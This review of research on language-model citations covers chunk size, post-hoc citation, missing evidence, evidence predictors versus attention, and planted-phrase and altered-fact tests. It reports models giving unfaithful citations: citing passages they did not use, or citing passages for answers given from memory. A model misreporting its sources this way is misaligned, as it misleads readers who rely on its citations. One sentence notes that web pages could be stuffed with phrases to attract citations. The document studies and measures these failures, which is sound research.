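Wang and colleagues describe these figures as the loss from sentence-level citation, which is slightly imprecise. Models rarely cite very many sentences one at a time, so half the comparisons start from chunks of two or four sentences. The 2% and 97% figures both come from two-sentence chunks. In the eight comparisons that start from single sentences, the gain is between 22% and 80%.

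Some of that gain comes from the scoring. Suppose a model cites four neighbouring sentences, one of which fully supports the statement while the others are irrelevant. Scored as four separate citations, they have a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, but if they are scored as a single chunk, both are 1, even though the reader sees the same text. For the largest model, in one range of cited text, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks.

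The team replies that recall, which they measure over all the cited text together, doesn't benefit from this leniency, and that it peaked below the largest size in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large chunks hurt, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain over single sentences is real. They also point out, fairly, that a model could have kept its precision high by citing only the one relevant sentence, since it wasn't required to add the others. When models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant.

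Matching the amount of cited text creates another difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for 339 statements when it had to list each sentence separately, and for 1,077 when it could reach that amount by citing one eight-sentence chunk. The 339 statements are probably harder to support, because the model listed so many sentences for them.

A simpler experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The team found the best chunk size for each dataset on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. Citation F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, depending on the model. The experiment still uses the lenient precision score, but its result looks like the best estimate of what a developer would gain by changing the chunk size. Across all the statements, moving from single sentences to the size with the best citations changed answer correctness only slightly,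 by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

The best chunk size also depends on the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, in one range of cited text, the best size was four sentences on HotpotQA, where the evidence consists of separate facts, and 16 sentences on summaries of government reports, where the evidence runs through long passages. Chunk size can also change how the models rank. In the same range, the 120-billion-parameter model ranked last of the four with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks.

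In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) want citations shorter than a sentence. In their example, someone asks when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The source sentence begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and goes on to list threats to "the reef". More than half of the sentence is irrelevant, and it doesn't identify the reef. Their annotators would cite only the opening words and an earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef.

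They annotated 800 examples this way, and half of them needed more than one piece of text. After fine-tuning on examples of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B reached a word-overlap F1 of 0.655 with the annotations, compared with 0.533 for the version of LongCite built on the same model. LongCite was trained to cite whole sentences, so testing it against shorter annotations was bound to lower its score.

Both papers give reasons to think a sentence is a poor unit of evidence, because its meaning often depends on the sentences around it. Wang's team include the surrounding sentences, while Chen's team pick out the important words from several places. A system could do both by citing a paragraph and highlighting the important clauses in it.

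Neither team measured how quickly or accurately readers could check the citations, although easier checking is the main argument for short ones. The Johns Hopkins researchers in Wang's team graded 200 statements themselves, and their impression was that chunks of one or two sentences often required reading the surrounding text, while with chunks of 16 or more sentences the effort went into finding the relevant part.

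### Citing during or after writing

A system can also write the whole answer first, then add the citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for the most similar pair of systems, both basic ones that retrieve passages. *Correctness* is the F1 score against the dataset's reference citations, so it isn't comparable with the GPT-4o grades above. *Coverage* is the share of reference citations that appear in the response.

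| Dataset | Correctness, during writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, during writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved passages (ALCE) | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.620 |
| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| Scientific references (REASONS) | 0.282 | 0.272 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.769 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.754 |

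Citing after writing had better coverage on all four datasets, but citing during writing was more often correct on three of them. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing when the stakes are high. They also asked two librarians experienced in checking citations to judge every system's output. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of responses cited after writing and 69% of those cited during writing. Citations that were made up or from outside the collection were common with both methods, at 37% and 41%.

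Some of the automatic scores are hard to trust. The paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet one system on LongBench-Cite has a recall of 0.066 and a coverage of 0.782. On ALCE, a system that cites afterwards without retrieval has a correctness of 0.881, more than double that of any other system, although the paper's main finding is that retrieval matters most. The human ratings are a better reason to prefer citing afterwards, but the average for each side combines different kinds of system.

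A citation that a second system finds for a finished answer can show that the source supports the answer, but it is little evidence of how the first system wrote it. In the fact-checking data, the statements were fixed in advance, so the citing model hadn't written them. Citing while writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. LongCite-8B, like FiD-Ex, cites only after making a statement, so the citation can influence later statements but not the one it is attached to.

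### Correct answers with missing citations

If a citation doesn't support an answer, either the answer or the citation may be wrong. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes these two cases. In its example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document has answered correctly but cited incomplete evidence.

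The CiteControl benchmark uses questions with known answers and known evidence, so it doesn't need another model as a judge. Each question comes with about 20 documents. The table covers some of the 18 models and shows how much of the required evidence each cited on the questions it answered correctly.

| Model | One document, answer stated (RepliQA) | One document, yes or no (BoolQ-M) | Chains of two to four documents (MuSiQue) | Chains and time spans (NeoQA) |
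|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

All four models cite almost perfectly when one document is enough, even if it only implies the answer. When the answer depends on several documents, most models cite too few. They usually cite the document that contains the words of the answer and omit the others needed to reach it, such as the one about Kinshasa. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) similarly found that, on biomedical questions with five documents, models cited only the first two 81.8% of the time.

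A missing link is a fault for a reader, but it may not be one in an account of what the model used. Buchmann and Gurevych require models to cite a document even if they already learned its contents in training. A model that learned the capital of the Congo in training might never use the document about Kinshasa, and leaving it out would then be more faithful. SelfCite's reward would also do little to encourage citing that document, since removing it would hardly change the answer's probability.

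The model's attention sometimes identifies evidence that its written citations omit. When models answered questions about scientific articles or summarized government reports, citations taken from a selected set of attention heads scored at least five points higher than the written ones for all six models tested. But on CiteControl, the two larger Qwen models' written citations were better than those from attention. Attention was best at finding the document that states the answer, while a search engine given the question and answer was best at finding the earlier documents in the chain leading to it. Every model got its best average when the scores from written citations, attention and search were added together.

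## A direct comparison of an evidence predictor with attention

The 2021 summariser's developers never compared its source pointer with its attention. *UltraBERT-JEV*, a November 2026 technical report by the independent researcher Astarag Mohapatra, makes such a comparison on a model that doesn't write text. The report scores a trained evidence predictor, average attention, AT2 and ContextCite on the same examples.

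The model, UltraBERT-380M, is an encoder that reads a document, a question and a list of possible answers together and picks one answer in a single pass. Each answer has a blank in front of it, called a *mask*. Encoders like this one learn to fill in blanks during pretraining, and Mohapatra fine-tuned UltraBERT-380M to put "yes" in front of the right answer. In the version used for the main comparison, the model picks the answer whose mask has the highest score for "yes".

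### A small network on a frozen encoder

For source token $t$ and answer $k$, the predictor takes the encoder's final vector at the token, $h_t$, and its final vector at the answer's mask, $h_k$. It outputs an evidence score between 0 and 1:

$$e_{t,k} = \sigma\big(\text{MLP}([\,h_t;\; h_k;\; h_t \odot h_k\,])\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and MLP is a small neural network with 512 hidden units. If $h_t$ were (2, −1) and $h_k$ were (3, 1), the product would be (6, −1), and the network would receive the six numbers 2, −1, 3, 1, 6 and −1. The product is large and positive wherever both vectors have large numbers with the same sign, which helps the network detect a match between the token and the answer. A sentence's score is the highest score among its tokens. After training, the predictor always uses the mask of the answer that the encoder chose.

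The 2021 pointer also combined a vector for each source token with a vector for what the model was producing, but its loss helped train the summariser. Mohapatra froze the encoder while training the predictor, so the predictor is an ordinary probe and has no influence on the decision, even through training.

### Human and generated labels

Four of the 13 datasets used to train the encoder come with marked evidence. In *ContractNLI* (2021), a system decides whether a contract entails a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In MuSiQue, the encoder gets about twenty paragraphs and has to predict whether they contain enough information to answer a question. *ProofWriter* (2020) pairs short theories, made of facts and rules, with questions and proofs. Nimble consists of decisions under written policies, such as whether to release a lost backpack to someone who claims it. It shares its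 name with an open decision model from Bespoke Labs. *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model had about 2,700 training items of its own.

Mohapatra describes the evidence in all four datasets as marked by people. That may be imprecise for ProofWriter, whose theories are artificial and whose evidence is probably derived from the proofs.

For other training examples, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, generated the labels. It received the correct answer and proposed up to ten sets of supporting sentences. It then scored each set with an adapted SelfCite reward, and the best set became the label. SelfCite originally scored a model's own response using that model's probabilities. The adapted reward measures how well the sentences lead Qwen to the correct answer, so the label does not depend on what UltraBERT chose or how it chose it. Like the human marks, these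 labels identify sentences that support the answer.

Some of the generated labels are also doubtful. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) explains that annotators marked evidence in ContractNLI only where the contract entails or contradicts the statement. For the other statements, the correct answer is that the contract doesn't mention them, and no single sentence supports that. The procedure still keeps the best-scoring set, however poor it is. Mohapatra didn't check the generated labels against human ones, but they made little difference. A predictor trained only on the human labels did nearly as well as one trained on both.

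### Average precision

The main measure is *average precision*, which scores a ranking of the document's sentences. For each marked sentence, one calculates the share of sentences ranked at least as high that are marked. Average precision is the mean of these shares.

Suppose a document has five sentences, two of which are marked as evidence, and a method ranks those two first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first position, where one sentence out of one is marked, and 0.5 at the fourth, where two out of four are marked. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.75. It would be 1 if the marked sentences were ranked first and second, and 0.325 if they were ranked fourth and fifth.

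The score of a random ranking depends on the length of the document. With one marked sentence out of 20, roughly the length of a ProofWriter theory, random rankings average 0.18. Contracts are longer, with a median of 71 candidate passages according to *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, and random rankings average only 0.07 when one of 71 passages is marked.

### Results on 889 examples

Mohapatra compared the methods on 889 test examples with marked evidence. The table's last column shows results for a second predictor, which uses a differently trained encoder and scores each answer by "yes" minus "no".

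| Measure | Average attention | AT2 | ContextCite | Predictor | Predictor, second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, all examples | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average precision, ContractNLI | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Average precision, MuSiQue | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Average precision, Nimble | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average precision, ProofWriter | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
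| Top sentence is marked | 14% | 23% | 44% | 54% | 74% |
| LDS | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.64 | not measured | not measured |
| Time per example | 69 ms | 71 ms | 1,860 ms | 68 ms | 72 ms |

On the same encoder, the predictor's average precision is more than twice that of average attention. On contracts, average attention seems to have done no better than a random ranking. The predictor is about 27 times faster than ContextCite, which has to run the encoder many times for each example. The predictor has no real speed advantage over attention or AT2.

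The predictor's lead over ContextCite comes from Nimble and ProofWriter. The two methods are about level on MuSiQue, and ContextCite is far better on ContractNLI (0.52 to 0.28), although it uses no evidence labels. Without Nimble, the predictor's mean score is 0.42, slightly below ContextCite (0.43) but still ahead of AT2 (0.33) and average attention (0.22).

A lot therefore depends on Nimble, where the result is strange. The encoder chose the right answer on only 47% of Nimble's test examples. The predictor looks for evidence for the encoder's chosen answer, but Mohapatra scored it against the evidence for the correct one. An average precision of 0.96 is then hard to reach unless the marked sentences are much the same whichever answer the encoder picks. The lost-backpack example has separate blocks for context, facts and policy. If the marked sentences usually come from one of those blocks,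 a predictor trained on hundreds of such documents could learn the layout.

ProofWriter may have its own shortcut. In one of the report's examples, the statement to check is "Gary is cold", and the theory contains that exact sentence, so a word search would find it. Word matching wouldn't always work, because many ProofWriter questions need a chain of rules, but Mohapatra didn't include it in the comparison.

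The second predictor did much better on contracts and MuSiQue, and matched or beat ContextCite on every dataset. Its encoder was also more accurate, which should help a predictor that depends on the chosen answer. But accuracy on ContractNLI rose only from 73.8% to 78.6%, while average precision nearly doubled. The second encoder's vectors probably represent the evidence in a form that a small network can use more easily. Mohapatra didn't run attention, AT2 or ContextCite on that encoder, and trained each predictor only once, so 0.55 is the fairer figure to compare with the others.

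The second predictor can also highlight single words, but only about a third of the words it highlights are marked, and it finds about a third of the marked words.

### The missing measure of use

Average precision measures agreement with marked evidence. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing sentences, so it is the only row in the table about what the encoder used. ContextCite scored 0.64, AT2 0.15 and average attention 0.09. ContextCite's higher score is unsurprising because it fits its scores to removals. Mohapatra didn't measure LDS for the predictors, and states that the experiment doesn't evaluate them as explanations of how the encoder decides.

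The two measures can disagree even when the encoder is right. For one test document, a 1998 nondisclosure agreement between Yahoo and Restrac, the statement is that the receiving party may not reverse engineer objects that embody confidential information. The encoder gave a probability of 85% to the correct answer, that the contract entails the statement. Clause 7 forbids reverse engineering and is the obvious evidence. But suppose the encoder had relied on clause 3, a general ban on using the other party's information, and would have given the same answer without clause 7. A method that ranked clause 3 first and clause 7 second would describe the encoder correctly but get an average precision of 0.5, while a predictor that ranked clause 7 first would get 1.

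When the encoder is wrong, the marked evidence is even less likely to be what it used. The softmax encoder's test accuracy was 73.8% on ContractNLI, 60.7% on ProofWriter, 58.9% on MuSiQue and 47.0% on Nimble. ContextCite's average precision on the same datasets was 0.52, 0.44, 0.33 and 0.33. ContextCite agreed best with the annotators on ContractNLI, where the encoder was most often right, as expected of a method that tracks what the encoder used. The predictor scored highest on Nimble, where the encoder was most often wrong. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but some of ContextCite's apparent errors on Nimble may be text that the encoder did use to reach a wrong answer.

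Measuring the predictor's LDS would fill the gap and take little extra work, because Mohapatra had already run the removals to test the other methods, and the same results could be used to test the predictor's scores. An LDS near 0.64 would be good evidence that the predictor finds the sentences the encoder relies on, while one closer to 0.15 would mean it mostly finds sentences that people think the encoder should rely on.

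LDS might be a little unfair to the predictor, whose scores can't go below zero and so can't show when a sentence makes the chosen answer less likely. It would be worth also removing only the top-ranked sentence and measuring how far the chosen answer's probability falls, since this test uses only the ranking. The examples that the encoder got wrong would be the most informative. If removing the predictor's top sentence barely affected those wrong answers while removing ContextCite's top sentence often changed them, the predictor would be a poor guide to the encoder's mistakes, which are what a developer most wants to understand.

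The methods also differed in training. The predictor learned from thousands of evidence labels, many of them from the same four datasets as the test. AT2 and ContextCite learned only from removals, and average attention wasn't trained for the task. Part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.55 must come from the labels. Learning AT2's coefficients from the evidence labels instead would show how much. There is precedent for this, since Lehman and colleagues trained a classifier's attention on marked evidence in 2019. If attention with the same labels came close to 0.55, the predictor's advantage would lie in its training data. If it stayed far behind, the encoder's vectors would contain information about the evidence that its attention weights don't.

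### From choosing an answer to writing one

Attention may do better in models that generate text. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite on the language models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested, but on UltraBERT its LDS was less than a quarter of ContextCite's. A language model produces a sentence over many decoding steps, and AT2 averages each head's attention over all of them, whereas UltraBERT makes one decision. UltraBERT also passes information between tokens in both directions, so a fact in the document could reach the answer's mask through the question, without the mask attending to the fact directly. These explanations are guesses, but they are reasons not to treat 0.25 as an estimate of how well attention can perform in a summariser.

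The predictor's task was easier than it would be in a generator. The possible answers were already written, and all 889 examples had marked evidence. A summariser sometimes writes a sentence that nothing in the source supports, and a useful predictor would then select nothing. Average precision can't test for this, because a ranking always puts some sentence first.

UltraBERT also processes the question and the document together, so each $h_t$ can reflect the question. When the document comes first, a decoder-only model computes the document's vectors before it reaches the question, so a predictor attached to it would have to do more of the matching itself, using the vector of the text being written.

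The finding most likely to generalize is that a small network can use a model's internal vectors to find marked evidence much better than averaged attention can. Suhara and Alikaniotis's experiments on news summaries agree with this, since averaged attention also matched human marks poorly there. This supports the 2021 claim about going beyond attention, as long as the claim is about finding supporting text.

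Mohapatra suggests training the decision and the evidence together next, so that training the predictor also changes the encoder. That would make the design more like the 2021 summariser's. The encoder might then rely more on the marked sentences, as the image models relied more on marked regions when Hu and colleagues trained the models' attention on them.

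## Tests of whether a model used the passage it cites

Researchers can test whether a model used a passage or only cited it by changing the passages and running the model again. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper with the Berlin example, sets out two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should give a different answer or reach the same answer another way. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

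Wallat and colleagues tested only the condition about irrelevant text. They thought testing the other condition would require understanding the model's internal workings better than current methods allow.

### Planting a phrase in another passage

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. It attaches citations to short phrases, typically about four tokens long. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages for the name.

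The team then copied the cited phrase to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the model again. In the *Rocky* example, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer, but now cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

| Passage that received the phrase | Altered inputs | Original phrase came back | Model cited the planted passage |
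|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The 57% is how often Command R+ cited a passage after the researchers had planted a phrase in it, under the conditions that produced the highest rate. They didn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The 57% also excludes 226 reruns in which the original phrase didn't reappear, because they had no matching statement whose citations could be compared. With those reruns included, the rate is 39% of all 702 altered inputs.

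The planted passage also didn't have to replace the original citations. Command R+ cites about three documents per statement on average, so adding one is a small change. Citing the Nixon passage was a mistake, but the other two citations may still have identified where the model found the name.

To check whether the planted passages could have supplied the answers, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the planted passage. In the 273 cases behind the 57%, the model reproduced the original phrase 21% of the time, compared with 41% when it received only the passages it had first cited. Most planted passages therefore probably didn't contain enough to answer the question. But 41% is surprisingly low for passages that had supposedly supplied the answer. They suggest that the model's wording is unstable and that some of the original citations may have been unfaithful.

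### Moving a citation with four words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt required every sentence to end with exactly one citation, so the model could now cite the planted passage only in place of the original.

In Khan and Bhuyan's main example, someone asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited the article about Ledger, which mentions his role in the 2008 film. Another of the five passages was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan took four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of that summary. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in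 its input.

A program chose the words to copy by taking the four consecutive words with the most characters. After the rerun, it found the sentence most similar to the original one and checked which passage that sentence cited. Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, whether or not the copied words reappeared. In runs with nothing planted, the words still reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so their reappearance doesn't show that planting had any effect.

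### Subtracting the rate without planted words

A model might have cited the chosen passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so when they leave the planted words out:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The main test adds words to a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite in its original answer. Without the added words, the input is the same as the original, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it writes the same answer again. The baseline rate of citing the passage is therefore 0%.

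The citation rate can be 100% before researchers plant any words, if they choose a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for its first sentence and passage 2 for its second, and the researchers copy words from the first sentence into passage 2. If they count a citation of passage 2 anywhere in the answer, the original answer already passes the test. With planted words, the rates on the four datasets were 79% to 90%, which shows only that the model usually kept citing a passage it had cited before.

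After subtraction, the effects are between −10 and −21 points. A rate that starts at 100% can only fall when something disturbs the model's answer, so these negative effects don't show that planted words discourage citation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence they had copied from, the rate without planted words was almost zero and the effects were +10.6 to +19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues had also counted only citations for the copied phrase, so the 100% control doesn't undermine their 55%.

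The main test has the opposite problem, because its rate starts at 0% and any disturbance can only raise it. The control doesn't measure how often four unrelated words would have moved the citation. The planted passage may also have supported the answer from the beginning. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same article. The prompt allows only one citation per sentence, so a model with two good sources has to leave one out, and switching between them is hardly post-rationalisation.

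Planting the words in a passage from a different question largely avoids both problems. Without planted words, the four models in the study cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The table shows the effect of planting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
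| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia questions) | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth (web passages) | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The effect persists with unrelated passages but is smaller. Khan and Bhuyan put the main result at roughly one citation in seven on the three Wikipedia datasets. Pooling their counts gives about one in eight, or one in thirteen with passages from another question. They don't know why the rate is much lower on RAGTruth, where the answers are also longer.

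### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also the starting point for several *search agents*, models trained by reinforcement learning to search for information and answer questions with it. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its agent only when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. *ReSearch* (2025) rewarded its agent for word overlap with the correct answer and for correct formatting, and neither paper penalized its agent for citing the wrong passage.

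*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for evidence. The agent copies out the relevant text before answering, and a model from a different family, Llama 3.2 3B, then tries to answer from that text alone. The agent gets a higher reward if the other model succeeds. Like SelfCite's reward, this favours evidence that is enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't measure whether the agent itself used that evidence.

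Khan and Bhuyan ran their main test on all three agents.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was significantly better than the base model. R-Search had a higher rate on every dataset, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points, and even there it wasn't significant when the planted passage came from another question. Zhao and colleagues told their agent to preserve the original wording of its evidence, which might have made it more sensitive to matching words, but nobody has tested this.

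The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a third. On RAGTruth the base rate was too low to fall by 7 points, but the estimates were more precise, and the confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.7 points for any agent. The results support the conclusion that training a model to answer correctly doesn't greatly improve how honestly it cites, which is weaker than Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that such training teaches it nothing about citing honestly.

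The agents had also been trained to search over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and didn't let it search. This makes the comparison fairer, but an agent might cite differently when it has chosen the passages itself. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models' rates therefore come from somewhat different sets of questions.

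*Beyond Correctness* (2025) evaluates the reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch. Khan and Bhuyan treat reasoning as a separate question from citation, since an agent could describe its search accurately and still cite the wrong passage.

### A penalty for citations that move

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to the reward during training, though they haven't tried it. A program would copy a few words from the model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then run the model again. If the model now cited that passage, its reward would be lower. The procedure needs no human labels or second model as a judge, but the model has to generate an extra answer each time.

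A model could avoid the penalty without becoming more faithful. It could always cite passage 1, so that its citations never change, or it could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where Khan and Bhuyan always put them. A removal-based reward like SelfCite's would help discourage always citing passage 1, because removing that passage would make little difference to answers that came from other passages.

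### Post-rationalisation or obedience

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. The prompt tells the model to answer using only the numbered passages and to cite one for every sentence, so when the planted passage contains the answer's words, the model may simply be following instructions by citing it. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

The Heath Ledger example shows that the model is bad at identifying which passage gives better support, but not that it answered without using the passages. The altered summary describes an episode about the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could guess the next word. It still doesn't mention *The Dark Knight*, and the Ledger article contains the whole claim, so a model that picked the better support would have kept its original citation.

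On either explanation, the model's citations are sensitive to wording. Its answer used "plays", as the planted fragment did, whereas the Ledger article used "played". A model may therefore cite a passage that repeats its answer's words even when another passage supports the answer better. Someone could perhaps exploit this by filling a web page with phrases that models are likely to write.

The test doesn't show whether the answer came from the article or from memory, because the citation could move in either case. If the model used the article both times, its original citation was faithful.

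A citation that stays in place can also be a post-rationalisation. A model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that states this rather than one about nightlife with "Berlin" added at the end. The rate at which citations move is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan go too far in concluding that a citation marks where an answer's words can be found and not where the answer came from, especially since at least 85% of the base model's citations didn't move to the planted passage.

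### How a model decides to cite

Some evidence from inside a model suggests that matching words plays a part in citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence.

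One important vector was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying this vector from one to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The vector apparently recorded whether the same name had appeared in the document. The vector at the answer was not among the most influential. Making the components involved in citing 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

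van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer. The experiment makes this plausible, but they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Matching names was also a good strategy for this task. The irrelevant documents stated similar facts about other things, so a model could tell them apart from the relevant ones by the name alone. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test.

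### Changing the fact in the passages

The other condition that Wallat and colleagues proposed, altering the relevant information, tests more directly where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it must have used the passages. If it repeats the original value, Abbas and colleagues conclude that it answered from memory.

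Qwen2.5-7B was given passages with altered dates. When the passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it, but when they dated the release of the first iPhone to 1967, it followed them and gave that absurd date.

Among answers that gave either the original value or its replacement, Qwen2.5-7B gave the original 8.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four largest models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers from the passages. Those citations couldn't support the answers from memory, because no passage still contained the original value.

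Wallat and colleagues would prefer a model to omit the citation in such cases or name its own memory as the source. The 14-billion-parameter model came close to this in about a quarter of all cases, where its answer gave the false value but also included the value from its memory and a warning that the source looked wrong.

These rates depend heavily on how far the new value is from the original. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original date 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, and a model that does so may still have relied on the passage when the date was correct. Leaving the original values in the passages' titles, as an earlier version of the test did, also raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate, to 18.7%.

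The test can also miss answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the correct value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but after the edit it followed the false value in 191 of them, so it was clearly using the passages by then. It could have relied on either memory or the passages before the edit, because the two agreed.

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to identify answers that came from memory without changing the passages and asking again. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an entailment model scored 0.53 and ContextCite scored 0.51 on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the entailment model's failure to the answering model choosing citations that agree with what it remembers. That would be a good explanation for ordinary passages, but the cited passages here contained the wrong value, which the entailment model should have detected.

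The best methods compared the model's next-token probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages, much as MIRAGE does. They scored about 0.78, but mostly by detecting whether the model could answer without the passages. When Abbas and colleagues considered only claims for which it could, the score fell to 0.65. Even with the model that gave the best results, fewer than half of the answers that the methods flagged as coming from memory came from memory.

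## Whether source links help readers check generated text

Calling a model's output "more interpretable" is partly a claim about its readers. A source pointer could help someone check a summary even if the pointer played no part in producing it. *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs* (Mani, Liang and Lipton, 2024) divides checking into finding the relevant passage in the source and then judging the statement against it. With a pointer, the reader only has to do the second step.

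In the thread about mice, BART generated advice to cover the holes with plastic. A reader who follows a link from that advice to the sentence about plastic containers can see the mistake at once, whether or not BART used that sentence. A link to a passage that contradicts the generated statement is even more useful than a link to one that supports it.

### Checking with and without links

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested links on summaries of medical notes. GPT-4 wrote each summary, split it into short claims and then matched each claim to a passage in the note, so the links may not reflect how it wrote the summary. Moving the mouse over a claim highlights the matching passage. Twenty people, mostly from a hospital's patient and family council, answered questions with the summary and note side by side, half the time with links. Each question had five options,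 and participants had to tick exactly the correct ones, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. Some summaries contained false statements GPT-4 had actually made, and experts had verified the rest.

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses links that help produce the text. For example, the model writes a reference to the field for the visiting team's city, and a program replaces it with "Portland". Sixty people recruited online each checked four basketball summaries, two with links and two without, against a table of match statistics. The researchers had altered some summaries by swapping one reference for another whose value differed from the correct one by at most two.

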